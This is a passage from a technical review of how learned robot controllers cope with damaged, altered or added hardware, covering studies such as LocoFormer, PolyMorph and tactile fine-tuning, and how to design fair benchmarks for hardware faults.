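RMA and similar controllers use a fraction of a second of history and work on one kind of robot. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) used a longer history and covered more kinds of robot. They trained a single policy on about 100,000 simulated robots, generated by a program that varied the joint arrangement, masses, joint limits and strength of the motor control. The robots had two or four legs, some with wheels, and none copied a commercial model. The policy outputs a list of target joint angles long enough for most legged robots, and each robot uses the entries for its own joints.

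The policy gets no description of the body it is controlling. A policy trained on one robot can store that robot's behaviour in its weights, but one trained on 100,000 robots has to infer how each of them moves. Liu and colleagues argue that a few hundred milliseconds of motion contain too little evidence to infer this.

They therefore used a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, that divides the history into segments. Each layer can draw on the segment before the one it is processing, so a network with more layers can use older history. In their example, six layers and 128-step segments reach back 896 steps, or about 18 seconds at 50 steps a second.

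The memory also survives a fall. During training, the policy gets a random amount of practice time on each body, in which it can fall and restart any number of times, followed by a final attempt. Training maximises the reward from all $k$ attempts together:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[G_1 + G_2 + \dots + G_k\right].$$

Here $G_i$ is the reward from attempt $i$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many bodies and runs. Rewards count for less the later they come in the whole series of attempts. Because the memory is not wiped between attempts, the robot can use what a fall reveals about its body to make up the lost reward in the next attempt.

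### LocoFormer on damaged robots

Liu and colleagues ran the same policy on physical robots, mainly a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a version of it with wheels, and altered the robots in several ways without retraining the policy.

| Change | First response | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A knee locks during walking | Tips forward | Walks on three legs after 2 to 3 seconds |
| The lower legs are cut off | Steps in place | Walks after 7 to 8 seconds |
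| A two-legged robot has no ankle motors | Falls | Walks stably on the third attempt |
| Stilts lengthen the legs | Takes a few unstable steps | Walks steadily |
| The wheels stop working during rolling | Keeps commanding the wheels | Walks, then rolls again once the wheels work |
| Extra mass is attached | Not described | Adjusts its gait and keeps its balance |

Three-legged robots were not among the generated bodies. To walk with a locked knee, the robot had to shift its weight backwards until the other three legs could support it. Cutting off the lower legs removed four joints, and the policy began to make progress when it swung the thighs much further than normal. The time for this test is uncertain because the paper's text gives 7 to 8 seconds but a caption gives tens of seconds.

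These tests show that one fixed policy can recover from very different kinds of damage, but not how reliably it does so. Liu and colleagues do not report how many times they ran each test or how often the robot fell, and they did not run another policy on the damaged robots for comparison.

The knee and wheel tests are the most informative, because the robot was moving normally when its body changed, and its gait changed afterwards. The wheeled robot also returned to rolling when its wheels worked again, which would be hard to explain if it had been using one cautious gait that suits every body.

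The study's measurements come from simulations of intact robots that the policy had not been trained on. Liu and colleagues tested ten such robots, each in 1,000 environments, and scored progress towards a goal from 0 to 1. LocoFormer averaged 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, close to the 0.99 scored by policies trained on each robot separately. Practice helped most on TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, where the score rose from 0.87 to 0.96.

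A comparison policy received a description of each body but could use only the last 64 steps, or 1.3 seconds at the same control rate. It averaged 0.78 and scored just 0.07 on TRON1. A long record of what the robot had done therefore helped more than a description of its body. This is good evidence that memory helps with an unfamiliar robot, but the physical demonstrations only loosely address whether it helps as much with a familiar robot that has just broken.

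### Estimating the changed body

*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrower problem with a shorter memory. One network uses the last 20 time steps, or 0.4 seconds, to estimate each joint's range and torque limit and the mass of the robot's trunk. As in RMA, a separate walking policy takes those estimates as input, and both networks train in simulation.

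In simulated runs where a joint's range shrank or the load increased abruptly, the estimates reached the new values within 0.4 seconds. This is not directly comparable to the 2 to 3 seconds that LocoFormer took with a locked knee, which is the time until the robot walked rather than the time until an estimate was right.

To compare controllers, Li and colleagues use a scale on which a policy that does not adapt scores 0 percent and an oracle scores 100 percent:

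$$S_{\text{rel}} = \frac{R - R_{\text{blind}}}{R_{\text{oracle}} - R_{\text{blind}}} \times 100\%.$$

$R$ is the average reward per episode for the controller under test. The "blind" policy always receives the description of a standard Go2, while the oracle is the same walking policy with the true values. Suppose, with invented figures, that the blind policy earns 10 points with a restricted leg, the oracle earns 30 and the adaptive controller earns 26. The score is then

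$$S_{\text{rel}} = \frac{26 - 10}{30 - 10} \times 100\% = 80\%.$$

The adaptive controller has recovered four fifths of the reward that the blind policy loses by not knowing about the change. The scale is less useful for mild changes. If the blind policy earned 29 points and the oracle 30, a half-point difference between two controllers would count as 50 percentage points. A robot can also score 100 percent without walking well, because the oracle may do badly with severe damage.

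Li and colleagues' method scored consistently high across both kinds of change. It also did better than a policy that, like LocoFormer, chose actions directly from recent history without estimating the body. This result may not extend to LocoFormer itself, which learned from far more varied bodies.

A real Go2 was tested with all three joints of its front right leg restricted through software or with battery packs on its back. Each condition had ten trials, and the changes were in place from the start of each trial.

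| Change | Successes without adaptation | Successes with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Leg joints limited to 30% of their range | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Leg joints limited to 10% of their range | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 2.5 kg load | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 5 kg load | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Overall, the adaptive robot succeeded in 23 of 40 trials and the robot without adaptation in 5, a difference too large to be chance. The differences for the most restricted leg and the lighter load are small enough that they could be due to chance. The closest condition to a fully locked leg in these trials was the 10 percent limit, where the adaptive robot failed more often than not, although Li and colleagues describe it as walking stably with a fully locked leg. At that limit, it lasted about four seconds on average, compared with two seconds without adaptation.

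They also restricted the leg or added the 5 kg load while the robot was walking. With the leg restricted, the robot began to use it as a crutch, keeping it on the ground while the other front leg swung forward. With the load, it lowered its trunk and kept its feet on the ground for longer. These mid-walk tests are single examples without success rates, so the evidence that the robot can handle a change while walking is again a demonstration.

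The estimator is fast partly because it estimates only a few quantities. Like Zhang and colleagues' RoboAda for arms, it relies on a preset list of the forms a change can take. None of the quantities specifically represents a missing lower leg, and Li and colleagues did not test one. LocoFormer uses no such list, but it needs more time and far more training.

### Weakened motors and the network's structure

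A policy may also need less adaptation if its network reflects how the parts of the robot's body are connected. You et al. tested this on a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. An ordinary network takes in all joint readings as one list. Their network has a separate unit for each of the 12 joints and passes information between connected joints. It also has units for each whole leg and for the ring of four hips, since a leg with a weak knee may need to compensate at the hip.

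The researchers weakened two motors at a time, which gives 66 possible pairs. They trained some policies with healthy motors only and others with 44 of the pairs. In the second group's training, they cut the pair's torque to between 5 and 20 percent of normal in half of the episodes and to zero in a fifth. The table gives the share of test episodes in which the robot stayed on its feet with one of the other 22 pairs weakened.

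| Training | Ordinary network | Structured network |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy motors only | 69% | 60% |
| Weak and dead motors included | 88% | 94% |

The structured network did better than the ordinary one only if its training included damage. Training made more difference than structure, and including weak motors in the ordinary network's training added 19 percentage points to the share of episodes in which the robot stayed upright. Each network had only three training runs, so the smaller differences are less certain.

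Training with damage also made the robots worse at walking when undamaged. In tests with all motors healthy, the ordinary network typically missed its commanded speed by 0.052 after training with healthy motors, but by 0.306 after training with weak ones. It never fell in either case. The structured network's performance declined less, with an error of 0.220 after training with weak motors.

Neither network receives a history beyond the previous action. Their success is therefore mostly tolerance of faults and not adaptation.

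### Networks whose weights keep changing

In most of these controllers, the weights stay fixed once training ends. Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano (2026), in *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, studied networks whose weights change continually while the robot moves. The change in each connection depends only on the activity of the two units it joins:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta_{ij}\,(a_{ij}\,x_j x_i + b_{ij}\,x_j + c_{ij}\,x_i + d_{ij}).$$

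Here $x_j$ is the activity of the sending unit, $x_i$ is that of the receiving unit, and the other symbols are fixed numbers for that connection. An evolutionary search chooses those numbers before the test by keeping the variants that walk best. No reward or error signal reaches the network while it is running. After each update, a scaling step keeps all weights between −1 and 1.

The damage test used a simulated four-legged robot with one shin shortened. The networks were trained on an intact robot and on robots with either front leg shortened, then tested on robots with either rear leg shortened. Dittrich and colleagues compared networks with changing weights to a fixed network trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning method for walking robots. The PPO network received significantly more reward in the conditions it had trained on. The networks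 with changing weights received more on the two unseen injuries, and their rewards varied less between familiar and unfamiliar damage.

It is doubtful that changing weights let a robot learn about its injury. In the damage test, the weights of every network with changing weights settled into a repeating cycle. Dittrich and colleagues had found similar cycles on an intact running robot, where the weights rose and fell in time with the gait. When they paused the updates, that robot could no longer move. The changing weights may therefore help produce the walking rhythm, and this rhythm may simply suit more bodies than PPO's gait does.

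Playing back the cycle of weights recorded from an intact robot on an injured one could show whether the weights respond to the injury. If the robot walked just as well, they would not be responding to it. A comparison with a fixed network that has memory would also help, because memory is another way to use recent evidence. The present comparison trained the changing networks for six billion time steps but PPO for only one billion, and it covers only two unseen injuries, both in simulation.

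### Legs that are robots themselves

A leg severed from a robot is normally useless, and damage to the central body can disable the whole machine. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot designed at Northwestern University that avoids both problems. It consists of identical modules, each with two rigid links, a motor between them, a battery, sensors and a small computer. One module can roll, turn and jump by itself, and five bolted together form a four-legged robot with a movable spine.

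Yu and colleagues prepared this robot for losing legs by first training separate policies for the intact body, for bodies missing one leg or both hind legs, and for a single remaining module. They then trained one network to imitate all of these policies. Its input is the last 60 steps (three seconds) of motion and commands, which doesn't include any signal of which modules are still attached. The network continues to send commands to severed modules and receive their readings, so the training data combine a damaged body with loose modules rolling on their own.

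Under the new policy, the intact robot walked at 105.3 percent of its speed under the original policy, a difference that was not statistically significant. In all three physical tests, with one hind leg, both hind legs, or all but one module removed, the robot moved further forward under the new policy than under the original.

The new policy had trained with the same sets of legs missing, so only the place of the cut was new. Tests in simulation covered new combinations of missing legs, such as two diagonally opposite legs or any three legs, and modules that stayed attached but had dead motors. The new policy beat the original in almost all of these simulated tests. But the original had not trained with damage, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from memory and how much from practice with missing legs.

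The problem may also be easier here than on most robots because severed modules still send readings, and those from a loose module that rolls away differ from those of an attached leg. A leg torn from an ordinary robot usually sends no readings.

A single module of Northwestern University's modular robots could roll over concrete and uneven bricks but not grass. The robots cannot yet reattach a lost module, so a person has to bolt it back on. The paper's findings are therefore weaker than the claim in the university's announcement, *These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026), that the robots keep moving whatever happens to them.

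### Why walkers seem to adapt better than arms

LocoFormer's robot walked on the stumps of its legs, while the arm controllers in the previous section recovered only part of the success lost to one locked joint. Some of this contrast comes from reporting, because researchers counted failures over thousands of episodes in the arm studies but gave no success rates for the most striking results with walkers. When Li and colleagues counted failures, their adaptive walker still failed in 17 of 40 trials. If walkers do adapt better, there are at least three plausible reasons.

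Varied training is the best supported factor. Walking policies train in simulation, where a program can easily produce thousands of different or damaged bodies, whereas vision-language-action models learn mostly from recordings of working robots. The results with weakened motors isolate this factor fairly well, because the same network with the same amount of training stayed upright in 88 percent of episodes with varied training and 69 percent without it. Researchers could run a similar comparison for arms by training one policy on recordings from a single simulated arm and another on the same number of recordings from many generated arms, then testing both on the same tasks with a fault that neither had encountered.

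Memory is a likely second reason, since most vision-language-action models receive only the present observation. But memory alone may not be enough. In Lian, Yu and Zhang's tests on arms, adding a history of observations and actions raised success by only a few percentage points. To measure how much memory helps LocoFormer after damage, researchers could lock a knee in three groups of otherwise identical runs. The policy would keep its full memory in the first group, have it erased once when the knee locks in the second, and be limited to half a second of memory in the third. If only the third group kept falling, recovery would depend on evidence gathered after the fault. If the second group recovered faster than the first, memories of the healthy leg would be slowing recovery.

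The third possibility is that walking is a more forgiving goal, since a robot that limps forward has usually succeeded, while an arm can fail by missing a cup by two centimetres. Cully and colleagues provide some support for this, as their results suggest that arms can also recover well when the target is large and they can try again. They used their search on a real arm with eight joints, under 14 different combinations of stuck or misaligned joints. The arm had to drop a ball into a bin, and it counted as recovered when its hand came within 5 cm of the bin's centre. It recovered in under two minutes in every condition, usually in less than 30 seconds and with fewer than ten tries.

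Making the goals equally strict would test this explanation. A legged robot with a locked knee could be required to walk along a line of small stepping stones, and an arm with a locked elbow could be required to bring its hand within 10, 5 and then 1 cm of a target. Another test could allow only one attempt. LocoFormer walked without ankles only after two failed attempts. Such failures do little harm to a robot that can be stood up again, but an arm carrying a full glass could spill it on the first attempt.

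## Tests that add a sensor, limb, tool or action

A policy has no input for a camera added after training. Its network multiplies each input by weights learned for that input, so the new camera's images have no weights and can't affect what the robot does. When a camera used in training fails, the policy still has an input for its images, which software can fill with black pixels or a flag. Adding a joint causes a similar problem, because the policy has no output for it.

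Task success is also less informative after an addition than after a loss. A robot that finishes its task after losing a part has managed without that part, but a robot that ignores every new device could still have a retained success of 100 percent.

### A second camera halfway through a search

Suppose a robot arm is looking for a block behind one of six boxes. Its only camera is on its wrist, so it has to reach behind each box, which takes ten seconds per box. After it has checked three boxes, an experimenter fits a second camera on the far wall, which shows the block behind one of the other three.

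A policy that uses the new view always finds the block in 10 seconds, while one that ignores it also finds the block every time but takes 10, 20 or 30 seconds, with an average of 20. A robot that goes straight to the right box may not have used the camera, because a robot that ignores the camera will do the same in a third of runs.

To use the camera, the policy has to receive its images, recognize that they show the same boxes from the other side, and abandon its search order. Engineers can make it possible to receive the images by reserving a place for them in the policy's input in advance. *RAPID* (2026) describes a robot system with sensors that people can swap in seconds without tools. When someone plugs in or removes a sensor, the system updates its list of connected sensors and fills the places of absent ones with zeros. This suits known devices that people add and remove, but a reserved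 place is not enough for an unfamiliar device, because the policy has never learned what its readings mean.

### Policies that accept any number of sensors

Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, avoided reserved places by giving every sensor reading its own copy of the same small network. Each copy receives one reading and the robot's previous action. In simplified form, the policy combines their outputs as

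$$m_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(q_j \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

Here $N$ is the number of sensors, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the two outputs from sensor $i$, $q_j$ is a fixed list of numbers, and $\sigma$ is a simple function that sets how much each sensor counts. A new sensor adds one term to each sum, but the number of sums stays the same, so the rest of the policy needs no new inputs. The order of the sensors doesn't affect the sums.

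The policy was tested on a version of CartPole in which the agent first has to swing the pole up. It scored 472 with the usual five inputs, 471 when each input was given twice, and 461 when five channels of noise were added. An ordinary network scored 593 with the usual five inputs but could not accept ten.

The policy needed some help with the extra inputs. Doubling the inputs roughly doubles the sums, so Tang and Ha halved the sums by hand. The added channels also contained nothing useful, so this tests whether the policy can tolerate new sensors, not whether it can use them.

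Their experiment with the video game Pong is better evidence that a policy can use added inputs. They divided the screen into small patches and hid 80 percent of them during training. The policy rarely won with those patches hidden, but it did considerably better when it received every patch in testing. The extra patches were the same kind of input as the old ones, though, so the policy did not have to interpret an unfamiliar sensor.

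In all these tests, the number of inputs changed only between episodes. Tang and Ha changed only the order of the inputs within an episode. Reshuffling the CartPole inputs every 500 steps lowered the score from 472 to 407, and doing so every 25 steps lowered it to 107, because each small network needs time to identify which input it is receiving. A network given a new sensor's readings mid-episode would probably need similar time. The method also keeps the outputs fixed, and Tang and Ha leave a policy that can control any number of legs to future work.

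*VersaCamVLA* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a method for robot arms, converts images from any number of cameras into a fixed-size summary and adds it to the normal inputs of π0.5. Han, Shi and colleagues train the summarising network on random subsets of the available cameras to predict the views from all of them, including those it did not receive. They report that the policy handles different numbers of cameras and new camera positions. The set of cameras varies between deployments, not during an episode, and the system needs each camera's exact position and lens properties. In the box search, someone would have to measure the new camera's position before the arm could use it.

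### One policy for two, three or four legs

*PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) addresses the output side with a walking policy that reads a file listing a robot's joints, links and masses. The policy treats each joint and its attached link as one module, passes information between connected modules, and outputs one target angle per joint. It has places for 15 joints, and robots with fewer joints leave some empty.

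Training one policy on such different bodies created problems. Penalties for effort add up over the joints, so robots with more joints would receive larger penalties. Oh and colleagues therefore divide these penalties by the number of joints. They also give more practice to robots that are doing badly. Without this extra practice, the two-legged robot Atlas did not learn to walk.

They tested the policy on two real four-legged robots over a 50-metre outdoor route with slopes and steps.

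| Configuration | Completed runs |
|---|---|
| Four legs | 20 of 20 |
| Three legs, familiar from training | 20 of 20 |
| Two legs | 9 of 10 |
| Three legs, not in training | 7 of 10 |

In the three-legged runs, the fourth leg stayed on the robot with its joints locked. The policy had trained on simulated robots with that leg removed, so the real robot also had to carry weight absent in training. In the unfamiliar configuration, runs failed when a swinging foot caught on a branch or a raised edge.

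These results show that one set of weights can control bodies with different numbers of legs, but not that a robot can use a leg it has just gained. Each body was fixed before the run and differed only between robots or configurations. If someone bolted on a leg, the policy would need a new description file, and it would have no place for a sixteenth joint. LocoFormer needs no description and walked on stilts and with added mass, but those changes altered its existing legs and gave it no new joints to command.

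### Shortcuts that an agent may never find

In *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), an agent in a simulated grid world collects keys and opens doors to reach a goal, and the rules change between two training episodes. A change is a barrier if it makes the shortest solution longer, a shortcut if it makes it shorter, and a delta if the length stays the same. The number of actions and the format of the observations stay fixed, so the agent never gains a sensor or an action. But two of the shortcuts resemble better hardware. One lets the agent pick things up from two squares away instead of one, and the other lets it move two squares per step.

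An agent can miss a shortcut because its old behaviour still works. If a locked door becomes unlocked, an agent that has stopped exploring may keep fetching the key. Likewise, an agent that has learned to avoid lava because it ended the episode has no reason to step on it once it becomes safe to cross. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a later account of the same test world, notes that an agent has to experience such a change to become aware of it.

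Balloch and colleagues measure performance immediately after the change and after one more episode, as well as the final level and the number of steps needed to reach it. Their one published example is a delta, in which a different key opens the door. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent scored 0.05 immediately after the change and 0.22 after one episode, and took about 300,000 steps to settle at 0.8. They give no results for a shortcut, which would have been closer to a hardware upgrade.

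In *NovelGym*, Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) add objects and actions to a task in which an agent gathers materials and crafts a pogo stick. After training the agent, they introduce a change between episodes, measure the immediate drop in performance, let the agent train further, and test it again. The agent's network has two spare places for new objects and two for new actions.

The table compares an agent that learns everything by reinforcement with a hybrid that follows a written plan and starts learning only when an action fails. Both succeeded in every episode before the change. The last column shows how much longer or shorter their episodes became.

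| Change | Agent | Immediate loss | Training steps to adapt | Later success | Change in steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees can be cut only with a new axe | Learner | 100 points | 114,240 | 97% | +63.1 |
| Trees can be cut only with a new axe | Hybrid | 69 points | 68,160 | 100% | +116.9 |
| New fences surround the trees | Learner | 100 points | 701,760 | 92% | +90.9 |
| New fences surround the trees | Hybrid | 41 points | 66,400 | 95% | +168.7 |
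| A new chest holds all the ingredients | Learner | 1 point | 24,000 | 98% | −3.5 |
| A new chest holds all the ingredients | Hybrid | None | Did not react | Not retested | Not measured |

(The printed formula for the last column gives the opposite signs, but Goel and colleagues interpret the chest result as a saving.)

The axe and the chest are both useful new objects, but only the axe is necessary. The axe test adds the axe and removes the agent's ability to cut trees by hand, so later success is good evidence that the agent used the axe. The hybrid never investigated the chest because its old plan kept working.

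The learner took 3.5 fewer steps, which is weak evidence that it used the chest. The task normally takes 13 main steps, but an agent using the chest would need only four: go to the chest, collect its contents, go to the crafting table and craft the pogo stick. The learner had also trained for another 24,000 steps, which could explain the improvement, and it was not compared with an equally trained agent in a world without a chest. None of the measures counts how often an agent opened the chest.

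### Giving a trained robot a sense of touch

Tests from 2025 and 2026 on robot hands and arms have better experimental controls, but they add the sensor through further training. In *Multisensory Continual Learning*, Clark, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a policy trained on 1,271 recordings without force readings and trained it further on 434 recordings made with a gripper that had force sensors in its fingers. They gave a comparison policy the same further training without the force readings, then tested both on a real robot.

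| Task | Without force sensing | With force sensing |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping a drawing off a vase | 5 of 15 | 11.5 of 15 |
| Inserting a peg | 9 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Picking up and placing objects | 7.5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |

Half points are for partial success. Force hardly matters in the last task, so its result cannot show whether the policy used the sensor. Wiping a curved vase depends on pressing with the right force, so the gain on that task is better evidence that the policy used the sensor. The peg result could be due to chance because there were so few trials.

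The sensor helped in two ways. The policy received the measured forces, and it also predicted future forces, which the low-level controller used to set the arm's stiffness. When the controller did not use these predictions, the scores were 8 of 15 for wiping and 11 of 15 for the peg. Comparing results with and without the sensor would not have separated these effects.

Adding a sensor can also damage old skills. The original policy scored 8.5 out of 15 at wiping a whiteboard, but only 0.5 after training on the new recordings alone. When Clark and colleagues mixed the old recordings back in, it scored 12.5.

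In *Contact-Aware Modality Augmentation for Fine-Tuning Robot Foundation Policies*, Park, Kee and Oh (2025) found that the way a sensor's readings enter the policy also affects success. They added contact readings to GR00T N1.5 on two simulated humanoid robots. One version put the readings in unused places in the list of joint readings, and the other passed them through a separate new network. On the Unitree G1, success at putting an apple in a bowl was 48 percent without contact readings, 94 percent with the unused places and 74 percent with the new network.

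On the other robot, the Fourier GR1, the comparison policy, which did not use the added information, had success rates of 51, 49 and 46 percent on three tasks. Adding the information through the new network cut these to 14, 15 and 10 percent, because the network had to learn from scratch and its output was a kind of input that the rest of the policy had never received. Using the unused places instead raised success slightly, to 56, 51 and 51 percent.

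### Devices that come with a description

When a language model plans a robot's actions, a person or program can describe a new device to the model in words, which avoids part of the input problem. Someone still has to supply the description and the software that runs the device.

In *Deployment Is Not Destiny* (Swanbeck, Salfity and colleagues, 2026), people plug unfamiliar sensors and other devices into working robots without restarting them, and setting up a device takes minutes. Each device comes with software that lists the actions the device makes possible, when they apply and what they achieve. A language model turns a spoken request into a formal goal, and a conventional planner combines the old and new actions to reach it.

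This is the closest case to adding real hardware during operation. In the team's demonstrations, robots located a radioactive source at a nuclear reactor facility and used thermal sensing to search for people in the dark. The first task almost certainly required the added device, because a robot can't locate radiation without a detector. But a person chose the devices, and the devices' software specified their uses, so the robots did not have to discover what the devices were for. The demonstrations also included no matched runs without the devices.

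In *Octopus Protocol* (2026), an AI agent works out what newly connected hardware can do and writes the software interface itself. *AEROS* (2026) tests the addition of a software skill. After an agent finished making dumplings, the system loaded a table-cleaning skill, and the agent planned with it successfully in all 100 trials. Loading could not fail by design, so the result shows only that the planner could use a skill with a ready-made description.

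Anthropic's *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with and without various aids, each present for the whole run. One aid was a cursor that the model could move over the wrist camera's image to get the name and distance of whatever was under it. The cursor raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten simulated arm tasks from 6 to 32 percent. A compass reading helped every model configuration tested to steer a four-legged robot, while depth maps made little difference.

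Berman and colleagues also measured the models' use of a VLA directly, by counting how often they accepted its proposed actions unchanged rather than editing or replacing them. Older Claude models followed the VLA about as often on tasks it could not do as on tasks it could, so using it more was not always better.

An aid can mislead the model that uses it. Berman and colleagues drew a crosshair on the camera image of a real four-legged robot controlled by Claude Opus 4.6. The model noted that a small bin was to the left of the crosshair and concluded that the way was clear, but it had not allowed for the robot's width. The robot walked into the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres.

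### Testing whether a robot uses what it gains

No one appears to have published an experiment that adds an unfamiliar sensor or limb to a robot partway through a learned policy's episode and compares the result with a matched run without the addition. Swanbeck and colleagues come closest to that timing, while the two studies of touch come closest to that comparison. Tests of restored hardware are also rare. Jo and colleagues released a locked joint mid-task, and LocoFormer's robot resumed rolling when its wheels worked again, but both policies had trained with those parts.

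The box search could become a sound test if the robot had time for only one more check after the new camera arrives. A robot that ignores the camera would then find the block in a third of runs, while one that uses it correctly would always succeed. Paired runs should share the first three checks and differ only in what happens to the camera. The table gives the expected success rates.

| New camera | Policy ignores it | Policy uses it |
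|---|---|---|
| Not fitted | 33% | 33% |
| Fitted with its lens covered | 33% | 33% |
| Shows the true scene | 33% | 100% |
| Shows the block behind the wrong box | 33% | 0% |

The covered lens tests whether the extra input itself disturbs the policy, as the new network did on the GR1. The false view tests directly whether the policy uses the camera, because only a policy that relies on the camera will go to the wrong box. This test works even when the robot has enough time to find the block anyway.

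A new tool can be tested with a task beyond the arm's normal reach, such as pulling a block from the back of a deep shelf with a hook. The researchers should record whether the hook moved the block, and repeat the task without the hook to confirm that the arm can't manage alone. If a language model controls the robot, they should also provide the hook without describing it, to test whether the model can discover what the hook is for. A run with the description but no hook tests whether the model checks that the hook is there.

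## What makes a test of hardware change fair

Covering the lens or supplying a false view, as in the box search, can show whether a single robot uses its new camera. Comparing several policies after a hardware change raises further problems. The altered task may be impossible, the policies may rely on different sensors, and one may have practised a fault that the others have never encountered. Each problem has a remedy, but most remedies require extra runs and some introduce new biases.

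### Checking that the altered task is possible

If no controller could complete a task with the altered robot, a policy's failure at that task is not evidence against the policy. Researchers can check whether the task is still possible by running an oracle, by looking for any policy that succeeds, or by asking a person to judge.

Cui and colleagues used the first two methods in LIBERO-RIG. To test the fault that rotates commands, they took human demonstrations, rotated every command by the fault's angle in the opposite direction, and replayed them on the faulty arm. These replays succeeded 93 to 107 percent as often as replays on the intact arm, even at the harshest setting, so the faulty arm could still do the tasks. Figures above 100 percent are due to chance, because each rate comes from only 20 replays.

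Replaying a recorded demonstration works only when a fixed formula cancels the fault. Larger gripper pads require a different grasp, and a recording cannot adjust its grip. Replay also wrongly suggested to Cui and colleagues that even mild changes in control rate made the tasks impossible. They replaced it with a scripted controller that follows the demonstrated path while rereading the arm's true position at every step. They used the same script for a moved base and a raised or lowered table.

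The script missed its pass mark on 30 conditions or parts of conditions, but the learned policies' results showed that the problem was usually the script. In 29 of the 30, at least one model kept 30 percent or more of its success rate with intact hardware, and in 17 at least one model succeeded more than 85 percent of the time. In the remaining case, there were 20 successes across four models.

Dropping all 30 conditions would have distorted the results. When Cui and colleagues tried this on four models, it favoured the less robust ones and reversed the order of π0 and π0.5 on table height. It would also have removed a slow-control condition that separates policies well, since π0.5 succeeded in 32 percent of episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 2 percent. The researchers kept every condition in the score and treated the checks as additional information.

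Success by any model is strong evidence that a task is possible, though only from the starting position where the model succeeded. Failure by every model does not show that the task is impossible, and a benchmark that kept only the conditions some model had solved would miss the weaknesses that all current models share. An oracle's failure is also inconclusive, because Attri's oracle for altered commands failed on delayed tasks that a differently trained policy could often complete.

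For CALVIN-MAX, Pakdamansavoji reports a human audit of 400 altered cases from one policy. The judge, who saw the change but not the outcome, found none impossible and two unclear. When a random sample of $n$ cases contains no impossible ones, the 95 percent upper limit on their true share is about $3/n$, or 0.75 percent here. That limit holds only if the unclear cases were possible and the single judge was right about the rest. A person can easily see that a block is out of reach but would struggle to predict that slightly larger pads will let a mug slip.

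The best procedure is probably to accept a success by either a feedback-using oracle or any policy as proof that a task can be done, and to save human review for tasks where the oracle and every policy fail. This procedure is laborious. In their survey *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction*, Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that automation often shifts the work from writing tasks to validating them.

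### Policies that never used the lost sensor

Six of the nine models that Cui and colleagues tested receive images from a scene camera and a wrist camera, plus the arm's pose. MolmoAct and LingBot-VA receive only the images from the two cameras, and NORA receives only those from the scene camera.

These differences affect the averages. NORA's mean success over the eleven faults is 55.0 percent, but two of the faults alter inputs that it does not have. Without those two, its mean is 48.5 percent, which better measures how it handles faults that can affect it. Because NORA depends on one camera, though, it has the lowest success rate of all nine models (11.6 percent) when that camera moves.

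A policy may also receive an input and hardly use it. Cui and colleagues measured this by corrupting the reported pose at the first step, when the images were still identical to those of an intact run. π0.5's first command changed no more than it would from the model's own randomness, whereas X-VLA's changed substantially. This check is easy to run, but a policy's reliance on a sensor can change during a task. In Suh and colleagues' tests, for example, the wrist camera mattered mainly before the gripper closed. Researchers should therefore repeat the check at the onset of the fault.

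Jiang and colleagues make camera losses more comparable by grouping cameras by role. For example, a policy with one outside camera and a policy with three would both lose their entire outside view. But the loss is more serious for a policy that depends on that view. Researchers should therefore list each policy's inputs and report each fault separately, even though this gives no single ranking.

### Choosing when the fault begins

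Suppose two policies each put a block in a bowl. The fast one grasps the block at step 60 and finishes at step 100, while the slow one grasps it at step 150 and finishes at step 200. The table shows where each policy would be in the task when a fault begins, under three rules for timing the fault.

| Onset rule | Fast policy | Slow policy |
|---|---|---|
| By the clock, at step 80 | Carrying the block | 70 steps before the grasp |
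| At 60% of the policy's own completion time | At the grasp | 30 steps before the grasp |
| When the hand comes within 6 cm of the block | Just before the grasp | Just before the grasp |

The simplest rule is to change the hardware at a fixed time, which works on any robot. Khoshnazar and colleagues did this for their mid-task joint locks. But the two policies are at very different stages of the task when the change happens.

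Jiang and colleagues time the hardware change as a share of the policy's own completion time. This corrects for overall speed but not for how a policy divides its time. The slow policy above, for example, spends three quarters of its run reaching for the block. The timing also has to come from a successful run with intact hardware, so the method cannot be used for scenes where the policy has no such run.

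Triggering the hardware change at a physical event gives the closest match between policies, and is usually the best rule when the harm from the change depends on the stage of the task. If the event is defined by the distance from hand to block, that distance is always available in a simulator, but on a real robot someone has to measure it. Pakdamansavoji takes the event from the undisturbed run whether or not that run succeeded, so success does not influence the choice of moment.

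If a fault is triggered when the robot nears the block, a policy that never gets near the block never experiences the fault. Suppose two policies each lose 20 points wherever the fault occurs, but one reaches the trigger in 90 percent of cases and the other in 50 percent. Their overall losses are 18 and 10 points, so the clumsier policy looks more robust. Counting only the cases where the fault occurred fixes this, but it compares the policies on different cases. Researchers should report both figures, along with the share of cases that reached the trigger.

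Time limits also favour fast policies. Pakdamansavoji allowed every policy 360 steps per instruction, which lowered the scores of three policies whose published results used longer limits. 3D Diffuser Actor was the most affected, completing only 38.2 percent of the relevant instructions even without a change. Running a sample of cases with a longer limit would show how many failures were due to the time limit.

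### How the scoring rule changes the verdict

Zhang and colleagues' LIBERO-MAX results for SmolVLA, a weak policy, and MolmoAct2, the strongest, show how much the scoring rule matters.

| Measure | SmolVLA | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the change | 26.1% | 80.3% |
| Success with the change | 15.0% | 66.9% |
| Points lost | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Share of earlier successes lost | 56.1% | 20.8% |
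| Relative fall in the success rate | 42% | 17% |

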